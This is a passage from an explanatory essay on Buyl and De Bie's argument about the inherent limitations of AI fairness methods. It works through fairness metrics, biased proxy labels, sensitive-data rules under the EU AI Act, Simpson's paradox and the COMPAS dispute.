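# Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie on the Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness

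## The article, its authors and the systems it criticises

In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2024), Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie argue that technical corrections cannot by themselves make the decisions of AI systems fair. Police forces, employers and lenders use such systems to help decide whom to watch, hire or lend to. The systems learn from records of past decisions and tend to repeat any discrimination in them. AI fairness is the technical field that measures and reduces discrimination in the outputs of AI systems. Buyl and De Bie survey others' criticisms of the field and group them into eight limitations. They still regard its methods as a valuable part of broader solutions.

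Fairness is broader than the field called AI fairness. It is the social and legal ideal that nobody should fare worse because of a protected trait, a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity that must not be a ground for discrimination. In slides for a talk on the article, Buyl and De Bie attach an asterisk to the words "AI fairness" and warn in a footnote that it "may not actually lead to fairness".

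Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie are computer scientists at Ghent University in Belgium who build the kind of method they criticise. Buyl joined the university's Department of Electronics and Information Systems in September 2019. His profile on researchportal.be (*Maarten Buyl*) lists three fairness methods he had published with De Bie by 2022, as well as a legal and technical analysis of disability discrimination in hiring. De Bie's member page at ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (*Tijl De Bie*), lists bias and fairness, explainable AI and ethics among his research areas.

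Buyl and De Bie first posted the paper as a preprint in December 2022, under the same title, and revised it in June 2023. It was published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, in February 2024, and they presented it that July at the Third European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness. The eight limitations stayed the same throughout, though their order changed and the tone softened a little. In the 2022 version, Buyl and De Bie wrote that the technical approach looked increasingly "unrealistic and harmful". In the published article, they instead mention concerns about treating technical interventions as a panacea, and add that people might even want fair AI to replace human decision-makers if anyone could properly remove its biases.

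### The prototypical system

Buyl and De Bie criticise one common design, which they call prototypical. They introduce it with the example of a university that wants a computer to score its applicants.

The university starts with past applications and the decisions human administrators made on them. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that connect applicants' details with the decisions. This produces a model, a procedure that uses a new applicant's details to calculate a score, and the university admits the applicants who score highest. If the administrators consistently undervalued women, a model trained on their decisions will probably undervalue women too.

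So far, the design does not address fairness. To add it, the engineers sort the applicants into protected groups, here men and women, and compare a statistic across the groups, in this case the share of applicants admitted. For this they need sensitive data, meaning data that record people's protected traits. (The "special categories of personal data" in EU law cover some of these traits, such as ethnicity, but not all.) Group fairness is the requirement that the chosen statistic be equal, on average, across protected groups.

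If the shares differ, the engineers can adjust the system at three points. Preprocessing changes the data before training, for instance by correcting past decisions that look biased. Inprocessing changes the training itself so that the algorithm avoids discriminatory patterns. Postprocessing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards. The article gives the simple example of adding the same amount to every woman's score until women and men get in at equal rates. The decisions may then count as fair, and the model has probably lost little accuracy.

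This works only if fairness can be expressed as a formula, the university knows every applicant's gender, every applicant is either a man or a woman, and gender discrimination is the only kind that matters. Buyl and De Bie spend most of the article examining assumptions like these.

### Counting errors

Equal admission rates are only one possible measure of fairness. Many others depend on how often the model is wrong, which is judged by comparing its predictions with the ground truth, the correct answer for each person. Often nobody has recorded the ground truth, so engineers use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it, such as an arrest for a crime.

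Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that the university wants to admit the people who would finish their degree, and that somebody knows who they are, even among those it turns away. A positive prediction means admission. Each applicant then falls into one of four classes. With 100 men and 100 women, the (invented) counts might be these:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: admitted, would finish | 30 | 15 |
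| False positives: admitted, would not finish | 10 | 5 |
| False negatives: rejected, would finish | 6 | 8 |
| True negatives: rejected, would not finish | 54 | 72 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here 36 of the 100 men and 23 of the 100 women would finish, so the base rates are 36% and 23%.

Statistical parity requires that groups receive positive predictions at equal rates. The model fails this test because it admits 40% of the men and 20% of the women.

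The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. For men this is 10 out of 64, or about 16%, and for women 5 out of 77, or about 6%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts not to have it, which is 6 out of 36 men (17%) and 8 out of 23 women (35%). Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. The model also fails this test, and women who would have finished are about twice as likely to be turned away as men who would have finished.

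A model is calibrated if people given the same risk score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Suppose a model gives everyone it admits a 75% chance of finishing and everyone it rejects a 10% chance. Of those admitted, 30 out of 40 men and 15 out of 20 women would finish, which is 75% for both groups. Of those rejected, 6 out of 60 men and 8 out of 80 women would finish, which is 10% for both. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated. A university could call the system fair by reporting only its calibration, and a rejected woman could dispute that using the false negative rates, with both relying on correct figures.

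### One adjustment in detail

The authors' own work shows what an adjustment looks like in practice. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, describe a family of inprocessing methods and the software for using them. The name is short for "fairness regularization term", a quantity that engineers add to whatever the training procedure is already minimising. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. With a fairret, it looks for the model with the smallest value of

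prediction error + λ × unfairness

where λ (lambda) is a number that the engineers choose. At λ = 0 unfairness costs nothing, and the larger λ is, the more error the procedure will accept in exchange for a fairer model.

Unfairness needs a number too. For statistical parity, which the fairret paper calls demographic parity, the simplest version starts from each group's violation:

violation = | group rate / overall rate − 1 |

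The model admits 40% of the men and 20% of the women in the table, and the two groups are equally large, so the overall rate is 30%. The violation is |40/30 − 1| for the men and |20/30 − 1| for the women, which is about 0.33 in both cases. One of the fairrets combines the groups' violations into a smooth approximation of the largest, which here is 0.33.

Dividing by the overall rate prevents a model from appearing fairer just because it admits fewer people. A model that admitted 4% of men and 2% of women would shrink the gap from twenty percentage points to two, but men would still be twice as likely to get in, and the violation would still be 0.33.

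The choice of λ can change which model training favours. If this model has a prediction error of 0.50, and a rival has an error of 0.52 but a violation of only 0.10, the totals at λ = 0.05 are about 0.517 and 0.525, and training favours the first model. At λ = 0.2 they are about 0.566 and 0.540, and training favours the rival. The mathematics does not determine which λ is right. The error term compares the model's predictions with the labels in the data, which in the admissions example are the decisions of the same administrators who undervalued women, so a low error does not mean the predictions are correct.

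Penalties of this kind push all the scores in a group up or down together, much like adding a fixed amount to every woman's score. A second type of fairret finds the nearest set of scores that would satisfy the fairness measure and penalises the model's distance from it. Buyl and colleagues tried both types on four datasets, with ten random splits of the data for each setting. For statistical parity, both reduced the violation with little loss of predictive power, and the second type did better. The results were much worse for measures such as predictive parity, which requires that positive predictions come true equally often in every group. On these measures, the second type usually made the model both less fair and less accurate.

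The technique works as intended for some definitions of fairness and less well for others. Its makers warn in their ethics statement that nobody should ever consider such tools "a sufficient solution" for real decisions, because the social and human side of fairness is outside the tools' control.

### Eight limitations, and the sense in which they are inherent

The limitations in the published article run roughly from the data outwards to the society in which people use the system:

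1. There is often no ground truth in the data, only a biased proxy label, which makes both accuracy and many fairness statistics unreliable.
2. The categorization of people into groups hides differences within each group and forces people into categories that may not fit them.
3. Almost all methods need sensitive data, which people may have good reason to withhold.
4. There is no universal definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can contradict one another.
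5. Engineers have blind spots, since they can correct only the biases that they have anticipated or discovered.
6. Solutions lack portability: what is fair in one setting may not be fair in another.
7. A model has limited power over the full decision process, the whole route to a decision, including the model, the people who use it and the institution around them.
8. AI fairness is open to abuse by anyone who wants an unjust system to look fair, or who wants an excuse for more surveillance.

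Buyl and De Bie use "inherent" to describe "fundamental, practical obstacles", a weaker claim than that the problems have been proved insoluble. These obstacles arise because the assumptions behind the prototypical system do not hold in realistic settings, and Buyl and De Bie decline to present them as research problems that the field could solve by itself. A better learning algorithm will not turn an arrest record into a record of crimes, or make a frightened applicant disclose her religion. People outside the field might be able to address both problems, for example if a police force changed how it patrols or an institution earned more trust.

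Buyl and De Bie's fourth limitation relies on mathematical proofs of impossibility. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan explains one such theorem, which he proved with colleagues. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, no set of risk scores can be calibrated in every group and also balance the errors between groups. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to computers. The other seven limitations rest mainly on evidence about how data, people and organisations behave, so they could be severe in one application and mild in another. This is a weaker claim than impossibility and easier to defend, but it also means that the list cannot be used to settle in advance whether a particular system is fair enough to use.

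Buyl and De Bie remark that many of the limitations belong to fairness as an ethical value in general, so "inherent" does not mean unique to machines. An all-human admissions committee would also have to decide what fairness requires and would have its own blind spots.

### Starting from the technique

Selbst, boyd and colleagues had already made much of this argument from a different perspective in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They hold that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of the technical tools within them. They term it an abstraction error to call an algorithm fair in isolation, and they describe five traps that follow from this error. Researchers may model too little of the system (the framing trap), reuse a solution where it does not belong (portability), or mistake a formula for the whole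 meaning of fairness (formalism). They may also overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it (the ripple effect), or forget that the best answer may not involve technology (solutionism).

Several of the eight limitations closely resemble these traps, and Buyl and De Bie credit the point about portability to Selbst and colleagues. As Buyl and De Bie remark in the revised preprint, the two papers have different starting points. Selbst and colleagues begin with society and ask what a technical tool leaves out, while Buyl and De Bie begin with the tool and ask what would have to be true for each of its components to deliver fairness. Selbst and colleagues also write as insiders, describing themselves as invested in fairness research and calling most of its individual contributions excellent on their own terms.

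The technical route lets engineers find the part of their own system to which each objection applies. But as Selbst and colleagues had already pointed out, someone who starts from the technology and works outwards never gets the chance to ask whether to build it. Buyl and De Bie briefly ask whether predictive policing can ever be ethical after long histories of biased practice, although none of their eight limitations is that the system should not exist.

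Buyl and De Bie have continued to develop tools for AI fairness since the article. With Defrance, they published *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods. Both then contributed to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a standard information sheet where developers can record how a method defines fairness, which data it accepts and where it intervenes. *BiMi Sheets* gives the portability trap as a reason for the sheets. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods over fifteen years, and a practitioner who picks one needs a way to tell whether it was designed for a problem like hers.

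## Missing data: true outcomes and protected traits

Two of the eight limitations are that engineers often don't know the correct answer for each person and often don't know which group each person belongs to.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Buyl and De Bie's main example of a missing ground truth is predictive policing. Suppose a police force's engineers build a model to predict who will commit a crime, using arrests as the proxy label. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person did. If officers patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, they will probably catch a larger share of that group's offenders, and the arrest records will make the group look more criminal than it is.

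A hypothetical example shows how this affects fairness statistics. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group commit a crime. The police arrest 60 of the offenders in the first group, which they patrol heavily, and 30 in the second. They never arrest an innocent person. A perfect model would flag all 200 offenders and nobody else.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
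|---|---|---|
| Offenders, all flagged by the model | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders arrested | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged but never arrested | 40 | 70 |
| Everyone never arrested | 940 | 970 |
| False positive rate judged by arrests | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who checks the model against arrests will count each offender who escaped arrest as a false positive. The model will then seem to discriminate against the group the police mostly leave alone, although it has made no mistakes.

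Correcting this apparent unfairness would make the model less accurate. To raise the first group's rate to 7.2%, the engineers would have to flag about 28 more people in that group who have not been arrested. All 28 would be innocent, because the model already flags every offender in the group. To lower the second group's rate to 4.3% instead, the engineers would have to stop flagging about 29 real offenders.

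A model that predicted arrests perfectly would flag 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. Its measured accuracy would be 100%, against 94.5% for the model that finds every offender, and its measured error rates would be zero in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would miss 40% of the offenders in the first group and 70% in the second, and people in the heavily policed group would be twice as likely to be flagged even though both groups offend at the same rate.

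Statistical parity would reveal this, because it only compares the share of each group that the model flags (6% and 3%) and needs no ground truth. But equal rates are an obvious target here only because, in this example, the groups are assumed to offend equally. A police force with only arrest records cannot tell a difference in offending from a difference in policing. Buyl and De Bie similarly conclude that, without an unbiased ground truth, nobody can measure whether the error rates of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, are fair.

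Information from outside the arrest records could help. If the force had a reliable estimate that it catches 60% of offenders in one group and 30% in the other, it could work out that each group contains about 100 offenders. It still would not know who the uncaught offenders were, and somebody would have to produce the estimate without relying on arrests.

### Two labels for the same pupils

In the ABCFair benchmark, Defrance and colleagues partly address the ground-truth problem. They use a dataset of 856 pupils with two labels for each: a guess about whether the pupil would succeed at school, made by people who saw some of the pupil's details, and the actual outcome. The researchers trained models on the guesses, much as an organisation with only biased records would have to, and tested them against both labels. The protected traits were the pupils' sex and their parents' education.

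Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, which is the trade-off that most benchmarks report. When the models were tested against the actual results, the fairer ones were also more accurate, which Defrance and colleagues call a synergy. The ranking of the methods changed too, and those that had managed the usual trade-off best did worse on the actual results.

We would expect this if the guesses underrated some groups of pupils. Raising the predictions for an underrated group moves the model away from the guesses and towards the real results, but this counts as a loss of accuracy when accuracy is measured against the guesses. Some of the accuracy that fairness methods seem to lose is then only disagreement with biased labels. Engineers who choose λ, the weight on unfairness in a fairret, by watching how much accuracy they lose may therefore set it too low.

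So a method can help even when its training labels are wrong, but it is hard to know when it has. An organisation that had only the guesses would see the trade-off, and might well pick one of the methods that did worse on the real results. The arrest example also shows that a correction can make things worse if the chosen fairness measure does not counteract the bias in the labels.

The evidence for this finding is also thin, because it comes from a single dataset with two labels, and such datasets are rare and often small. Defrance and colleagues call the actual results "unbiased" only to contrast them with the guesses, and accept that some bias probably remains. For instance, a pupil's result may depend on how a teacher marks. The school did have a result for every pupil, regardless of the guesses, whereas a university never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have finished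 their degrees.

### Why the methods need protected traits

Even with perfect labels, a university cannot calculate the share of women it admits without knowing which applicants are women. Deleting gender from the records would not prevent discrimination, because a model can often infer gender from other details. It would also leave the university unable to check for discrimination.

How much sensitive data a method needs depends partly on when it intervenes. To add a fixed amount to every woman's score, the university must know the gender of each new applicant for as long as it uses the system. Defrance and colleagues write that some postprocessing methods have this requirement and that it is often infeasible in practice. A penalty applied during training can work with only the traits of people in the training data, though the university would need more data later to check the results.

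Buyl and De Bie point out that people in disadvantaged groups may refuse to share their protected traits because past discrimination has led them to distrust institutions. They add that practitioners most often attribute people's reluctance to doubt that sharing the data will benefit them. Disclosure can also cause serious harm. Revealing that someone is gay or transgender, for example, can cause distress and expose them to violence or rejection.

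LinkedIn ran into this problem when it tried to check its ranking systems for racial bias. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company asks members about their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, which about 6% of its US members have answered. Those members may differ from the rest. The team tried to correct for this statistically and could recover the direction of a bias, but had trouble estimating its size accurately.

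Osoba and colleagues also warn that if a company collects more data, someone might identify individuals from published totals, or use a dataset gathered for fairness to discriminate. They argue that such harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect, and that the risk grows with the amount of data and how long the company keeps it. But without any measurement, the company would not find the bias.

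### Measuring bias without individual records

LinkedIn's system uses a member's surname, location and US census tables from 2010 to calculate the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories. It then counts each member fractionally towards every group, rather than assigning anyone a race. Someone with a 70% probability of being Hispanic counts as 0.7 of a person in the Hispanic average, and the other 0.3 is divided among the remaining groups.

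The system also uses the survey answers, but randomly changes some of them first. For example, it might keep a true answer half the time and substitute each of the other five categories a tenth of the time, so no one can tell for certain from a single record what the person answered. One team then holds the demographic estimates and another holds the ranking results. They exchange only encrypted data, decrypt only the totals, and delete everything about individual members afterwards. LinkedIn has used the system to test two of its ranking systems.

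These precautions do more to protect members than to ensure a correct measurement. For example, 100 members might all have surnames and locations that imply a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white. In fact, 50 of them are Black and 50 are white, and an algorithm recommends all of the white members to recruiters and none of the Black ones. Each member counts as half a person in each group, so the estimated recommendation rate is 50% for both and the figures don't show the discrimination.

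This is an extreme case, but it shows that the estimates assume race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and location. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge bias in such estimates and the narrow set of categories as known limitations. The technique also works only for traits that a surname and location help to predict, which rules out disability and sexual orientation for most purposes.

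Another approach is to report a range instead of a single figure. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a census that links occupation to ethnicity. They find every combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fits both sources, and calculate how unfair the bank's model would be under each.

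Suppose 90 out of 100 clerks get loans, and the census shows that half of all clerks belong to an ethnic minority. Even if all ten refusals went to minority clerks, 40 of those 50 would still get loans, so their approval rate must be between 80% and 100%. If only 50 of the 100 clerks get loans, the minority's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. LinkedIn's kind of estimate would give 50%, but a range at least makes the bank's uncertainty clear.

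Ramineni and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated cases in which they knew the right answer, and the range always contained it. They also tried using the average of each range as a single estimate of the gap between two groups' approval rates. The errors nearly cancelled out across all the cases, but they had a spread of about 15 percentage points, so the estimate could be far off for a bank judging only its own case.

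The method needs at least one variable that appears in both sources, and a census population that resembles the people the model will assess. The experiments used only three variables, each with two possible values, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method also depends on a census that has already asked people for their ethnicity, so someone still has to collect the sensitive data. Like LinkedIn's system, it produces figures about groups, so an engineer who wanted to raise a particular group's scores would still have to find out who was in it.

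### From the draft AI Act to Article 4a

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing special categories of personal data, with narrow exceptions. Buyl and De Bie noted the "stark contrast" between this protection and a clause in the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, that allowed developers to use such data to monitor, detect and correct bias in high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include many used for employment, education and access to essential services.

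The adopted Act, in force since August 2024, contained this permission as Article 10(5). The permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, roughly the organisations that develop them and put them on the market, and only where the processing was "strictly necessary". Article 10 also requires these providers to examine their datasets for bias and take measures to correct it, as van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Article 10(5) did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, or anyone whose system fell outside the high-risk class.

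In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a that providers and deployers of all AI systems and models could use. The proposal would also weaken the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", adding "and proportionate" for the newly included organisations.

Two data protection bodies responded in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they supported a wider permission in principle, because uncorrected bias can harm many more people than the processing does and no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they wanted the strict necessity requirement restored for everyone. Outside the high-risk class, they wanted the permission limited to cases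 where bias posed a sufficiently serious risk, with examples of such cases. They also complained that the word "may" left unclear whether the Commission meant to allow bias checks or require them, and insisted that data protection authorities should supervise the processing.

The Council and the European Parliament both raised the test back to strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. It deletes Article 10(5) and gives the permission to two sets of organisations:

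- Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary for the detection and correction of bias that Article 10 demands.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may do so where it is strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

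Both must also comply with the GDPR or the equivalent rules for public bodies and police, and meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The organisation puts technical limits on reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
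4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The final text meets several of the authorities' objections. It states that the second permission creates no obligation to look for bias. It also gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk class. But Article 4a sets no separate threshold of seriousness for such systems.

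Article 4a of the AI Act applies only to the GDPR's special categories of data, which the *Article 4a* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists beside the text. They include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A university would therefore rely on the GDPR's ordinary rules to compare men and women, but would need Article 4a to compare ethnic groups.

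The permission already applies, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duty to examine datasets for bias until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The European Union says it made the permission available early partly so that providers could prepare for the duty.

### What permission can and cannot supply

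Before Article 4a, an employer that wanted to test its recruitment software for ethnic bias might have feared that collecting the necessary data was illegal. The article gives the employer a legal basis if it meets the conditions. The limits on reuse and the duty to delete the data also address some of the dangers that make people reluctant to share it.

The safeguards can also make it harder to check for bias. If read literally, the ban on access by other parties could prevent an employer from giving the data to an independent auditor, who might be more trustworthy than the employer. Because the data must be deleted, a later check may require collecting data again. The first condition also gives methods like the one from Ramineni and colleagues some legal importance, since an organisation that could get a sufficiently narrow range from census tables would struggle to show that it needed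 individual records.

Permission to process data also doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. Job applicants who suspect that an employer will use their religion against them can still leave the question blank, and a statute is unlikely to reassure many of them. LinkedIn's 6% response came from a voluntary survey. Article 4a deals mainly with the law, but Buyl and De Bie's objection on this point is as much about trust.

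Article 4a does not supply the missing ground truth. In the arrest example, the engineers knew which group every person belonged to, but the false positive rates were still wrong. A developer of policing software could use Article 4a to record the ethnicity of everyone in its data and would still not know about the 110 offenders whom the police never arrested.

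## Why groups and definitions of fairness depend on context

Even an organisation with perfect labels and full data on protected traits would have to decide which groups to compare and which statistic to equalise between them. Buyl and De Bie argue that no single choice of groups or statistic suits every case.

### The circularity of individual fairness

One way to avoid choosing groups would be to compare individuals. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar results. Formally, the difference between two people's scores must not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between them, a measure of how much they differ in what matters for the task.

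The university would need an unbiased way to measure that distance. School grades would not work if teachers marked girls down, because a woman and an equally able man would then count as different. With an unbiased measure, the university could already build a fair classifier by starting from a few applicants it had certainly judged correctly and giving everyone else a score close to that of the most similar of them. Buyl and De Bie conclude that developing the test is as hard as the problem it was supposed to solve, which is why most methods compare group averages instead.

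### Berkeley's admissions

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. This looks like discrimination against women. But each department made its own decisions, and Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
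|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Buyl and De Bie name C and D as the exceptions, but the figures show C and E. The overall gap comes from where people applied. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues remove this effect by giving each department the same weight for both sexes, which makes the average admission rates 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

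Which figures to use depends on the question. The departmental figures are useful for finding biased decisions, since the departments made the decisions. The overall figures are relevant to why the university had so few places in the subjects that women applied for. Buyl and De Bie recommend neither level, and warn only that the choice can change the conclusion. It can also change the correction. If engineers had added a fixed amount to every woman's score until the overall rates matched, they would have widened the gap in department A, where women were already 20 percentage points ahead.

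### Discrimination within a group

Averages can also hide a badly treated subgroup. Suppose a system makes these (invented) decisions about 140 people:

| | Positive decisions | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| Darker-skinned men | 21 | 30 | 70% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 21 | 30 | 70% |
| Darker-skinned women | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Men receive 45 positive decisions out of 90 and women 25 out of 50, so the rate is 50% for both. The totals for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people are the same. The system therefore satisfies statistical parity for gender and for skin tone, yet only 20% of darker-skinned women get a positive decision. Buyl and De Bie use a similar example and call the problem fairness gerrymandering, a term from the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues.

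The obvious solution, comparing every combination of traits, can leave too few people in each subgroup to estimate rates reliably. Two traits with two values each make four subgroups, but ten such traits make 1,024, so a dataset of 10,000 people would have fewer than ten people per subgroup on average. If the true rate of positive decisions were 50%, a subgroup of 20 people would show a rate of 20% or less by chance only about 0.6% of the time. With five people, this would happen about 19% of the time, so an auditor could conclude very little from such a low rate.

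Someone also has to decide where to draw the lines between groups. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a lender that could find no gap between people under 30 and people over 60, even though applicants aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Buyl and De Bie point out that disability covers very different conditions, that gender and sexual orientation are private, and that people may report their ethnicity differently depending on the time and place. The law doesn't provide a single list of protected traits. Regoli and colleagues show that the EU's equality directives cover ethnic origin in employment, education, and goods and services, but cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment.

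Kearns and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2018. Their auditor uses a learning algorithm to search a large, predefined collection of subgroups for the worst violation, instead of checking them one by one. They multiply the gap between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, so that tiny subgroups with unreliable rates don't dominate. The result is about 0.043 both for the darker-skinned women in the table (0.30 × 20/140) and for the lighter-skinned men (0.10 × 60/140). By this measure, a rate of 20% in a small subgroup is no worse than a rate of 40% in a large one, and an auditor who tolerated violations of up to 0.05 would approve the system.

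Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a related method, multicalibration, in the same year. The algorithm looks for a subgroup whose scores are wrong, such as one where people with a score of 30% have the outcome 45% of the time. It corrects those scores and repeats the search until every sufficiently large subgroup in a specified collection is approximately calibrated. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the method can make a model more accurate as well as fairer. However, it relies on recorded outcomes, so a model trained on arrests would be calibrated to arrests rather than to crimes. It also covers only subgroups that the available data can describe, and it does not equalise error rates.

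These methods weaken the objection that there are too many combinations to check. They don't help someone whose disability or ethnicity is recorded badly in the data, and a person still has to choose which subgroups to check and set the tolerance.

### Definitions that conflict

Once the university has chosen its groups, it still has to choose a statistic for comparing them. Buyl and De Bie ask whether groups should get equal shares of a resource or shares that reflect their needs and contributions, and they cite a 2018 survey that lists 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no predictions alone. The problem is older than machine learning. According to Regoli and colleagues, researchers who studied bias in educational and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had found several incompatible measures by the mid-1970s. Their work had mostly ended by the close of the decade,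 probably in part because they couldn't agree on what counted as unfair.

A small example shows the conflict. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and the base rates are 50% and 20%. Two models make the same predictions for group A and different ones for group B:

| | Group A, both models | Group B, first model | Group B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 | 4 |
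| False negatives | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 64 | 76 |
| Positive predictions | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies, and precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The first model satisfies equalized odds, but it gives positive predictions to 50% of group A and 32% of group B, which violates statistical parity. Its precision is also much lower in group B. The second model is equally precise in both groups, but people without the outcome are four times as likely to get a false positive in group A as in group B.

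More careful engineering could not remove this conflict. For any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only the first factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's, unless the model's positive predictions are always right or it never finds a true positive.

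### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. ProPublica found that its errors in both directions favoured white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score.

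The developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica was using the wrong measure. Police later arrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores, so such a score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, the two sides agreed on the data but disagreed about how to measure bias.

The formula shows how both sides could be right. In the same data, the base rates of re-arrest were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even with a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 65% in both groups, COMPAS would have had false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Both sides' figures also rely on re-arrest, which is only a proxy for reoffending.

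### Three replies

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but organisations may accept approximate equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked whether precision, false positive rates and false negative rates could each differ between groups by only a few percentage points. Allowing a difference of five points, they found many combinations of values that met this condition when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes by up to 20.

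They also looked for selections of real people that met all three requirements, using five datasets on school results, loans, diabetes, and American incomes and living conditions. They found a selection size that worked for all but three of the 32 combinations of outcome and protected trait. One of the three exceptions was a German test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. But the researchers knew the true outcomes when they chose these selections. The results show that a fair selection exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make it without knowing the outcomes.

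A margin in percentage points can also allow large relative differences when the rates are small. Suppose a model for groups A and B keeps its precision at 80% but finds only 20% of the people with the outcome. The false positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%, which is within the five-point margin, although group A's rate is still four times as high. Bell and colleagues found it easier to satisfy all three requirements when selecting fewer people. They attribute this to higher precision, but the smaller rates may be part of the reason. They also prove that splitting groups into subgroups can increase the largest difference in base rates but never reduce it, so protecting subgroups tends to make the conflict worse.

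Another reply is to work out which definitions can hold together exactly. Defrance and De Bie (2023) did this in *Maximal Fairness* for seven common measures, with two groups and yes-or-no predictions. They found that any two of the measures can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. Each model in the table satisfies one of those five sets. The first has the same true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy (80%) in both groups. The second has the same true positive rate, precision and ratio of false positives to false negatives in both groups.

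One of the five sets seems to contradict Buyl and De Bie, who write that statistical parity and equalized odds can hold together only in trivial cases when base rates differ. Defrance and De Bie count the combination as possible. But a group's rate of positive predictions is

p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

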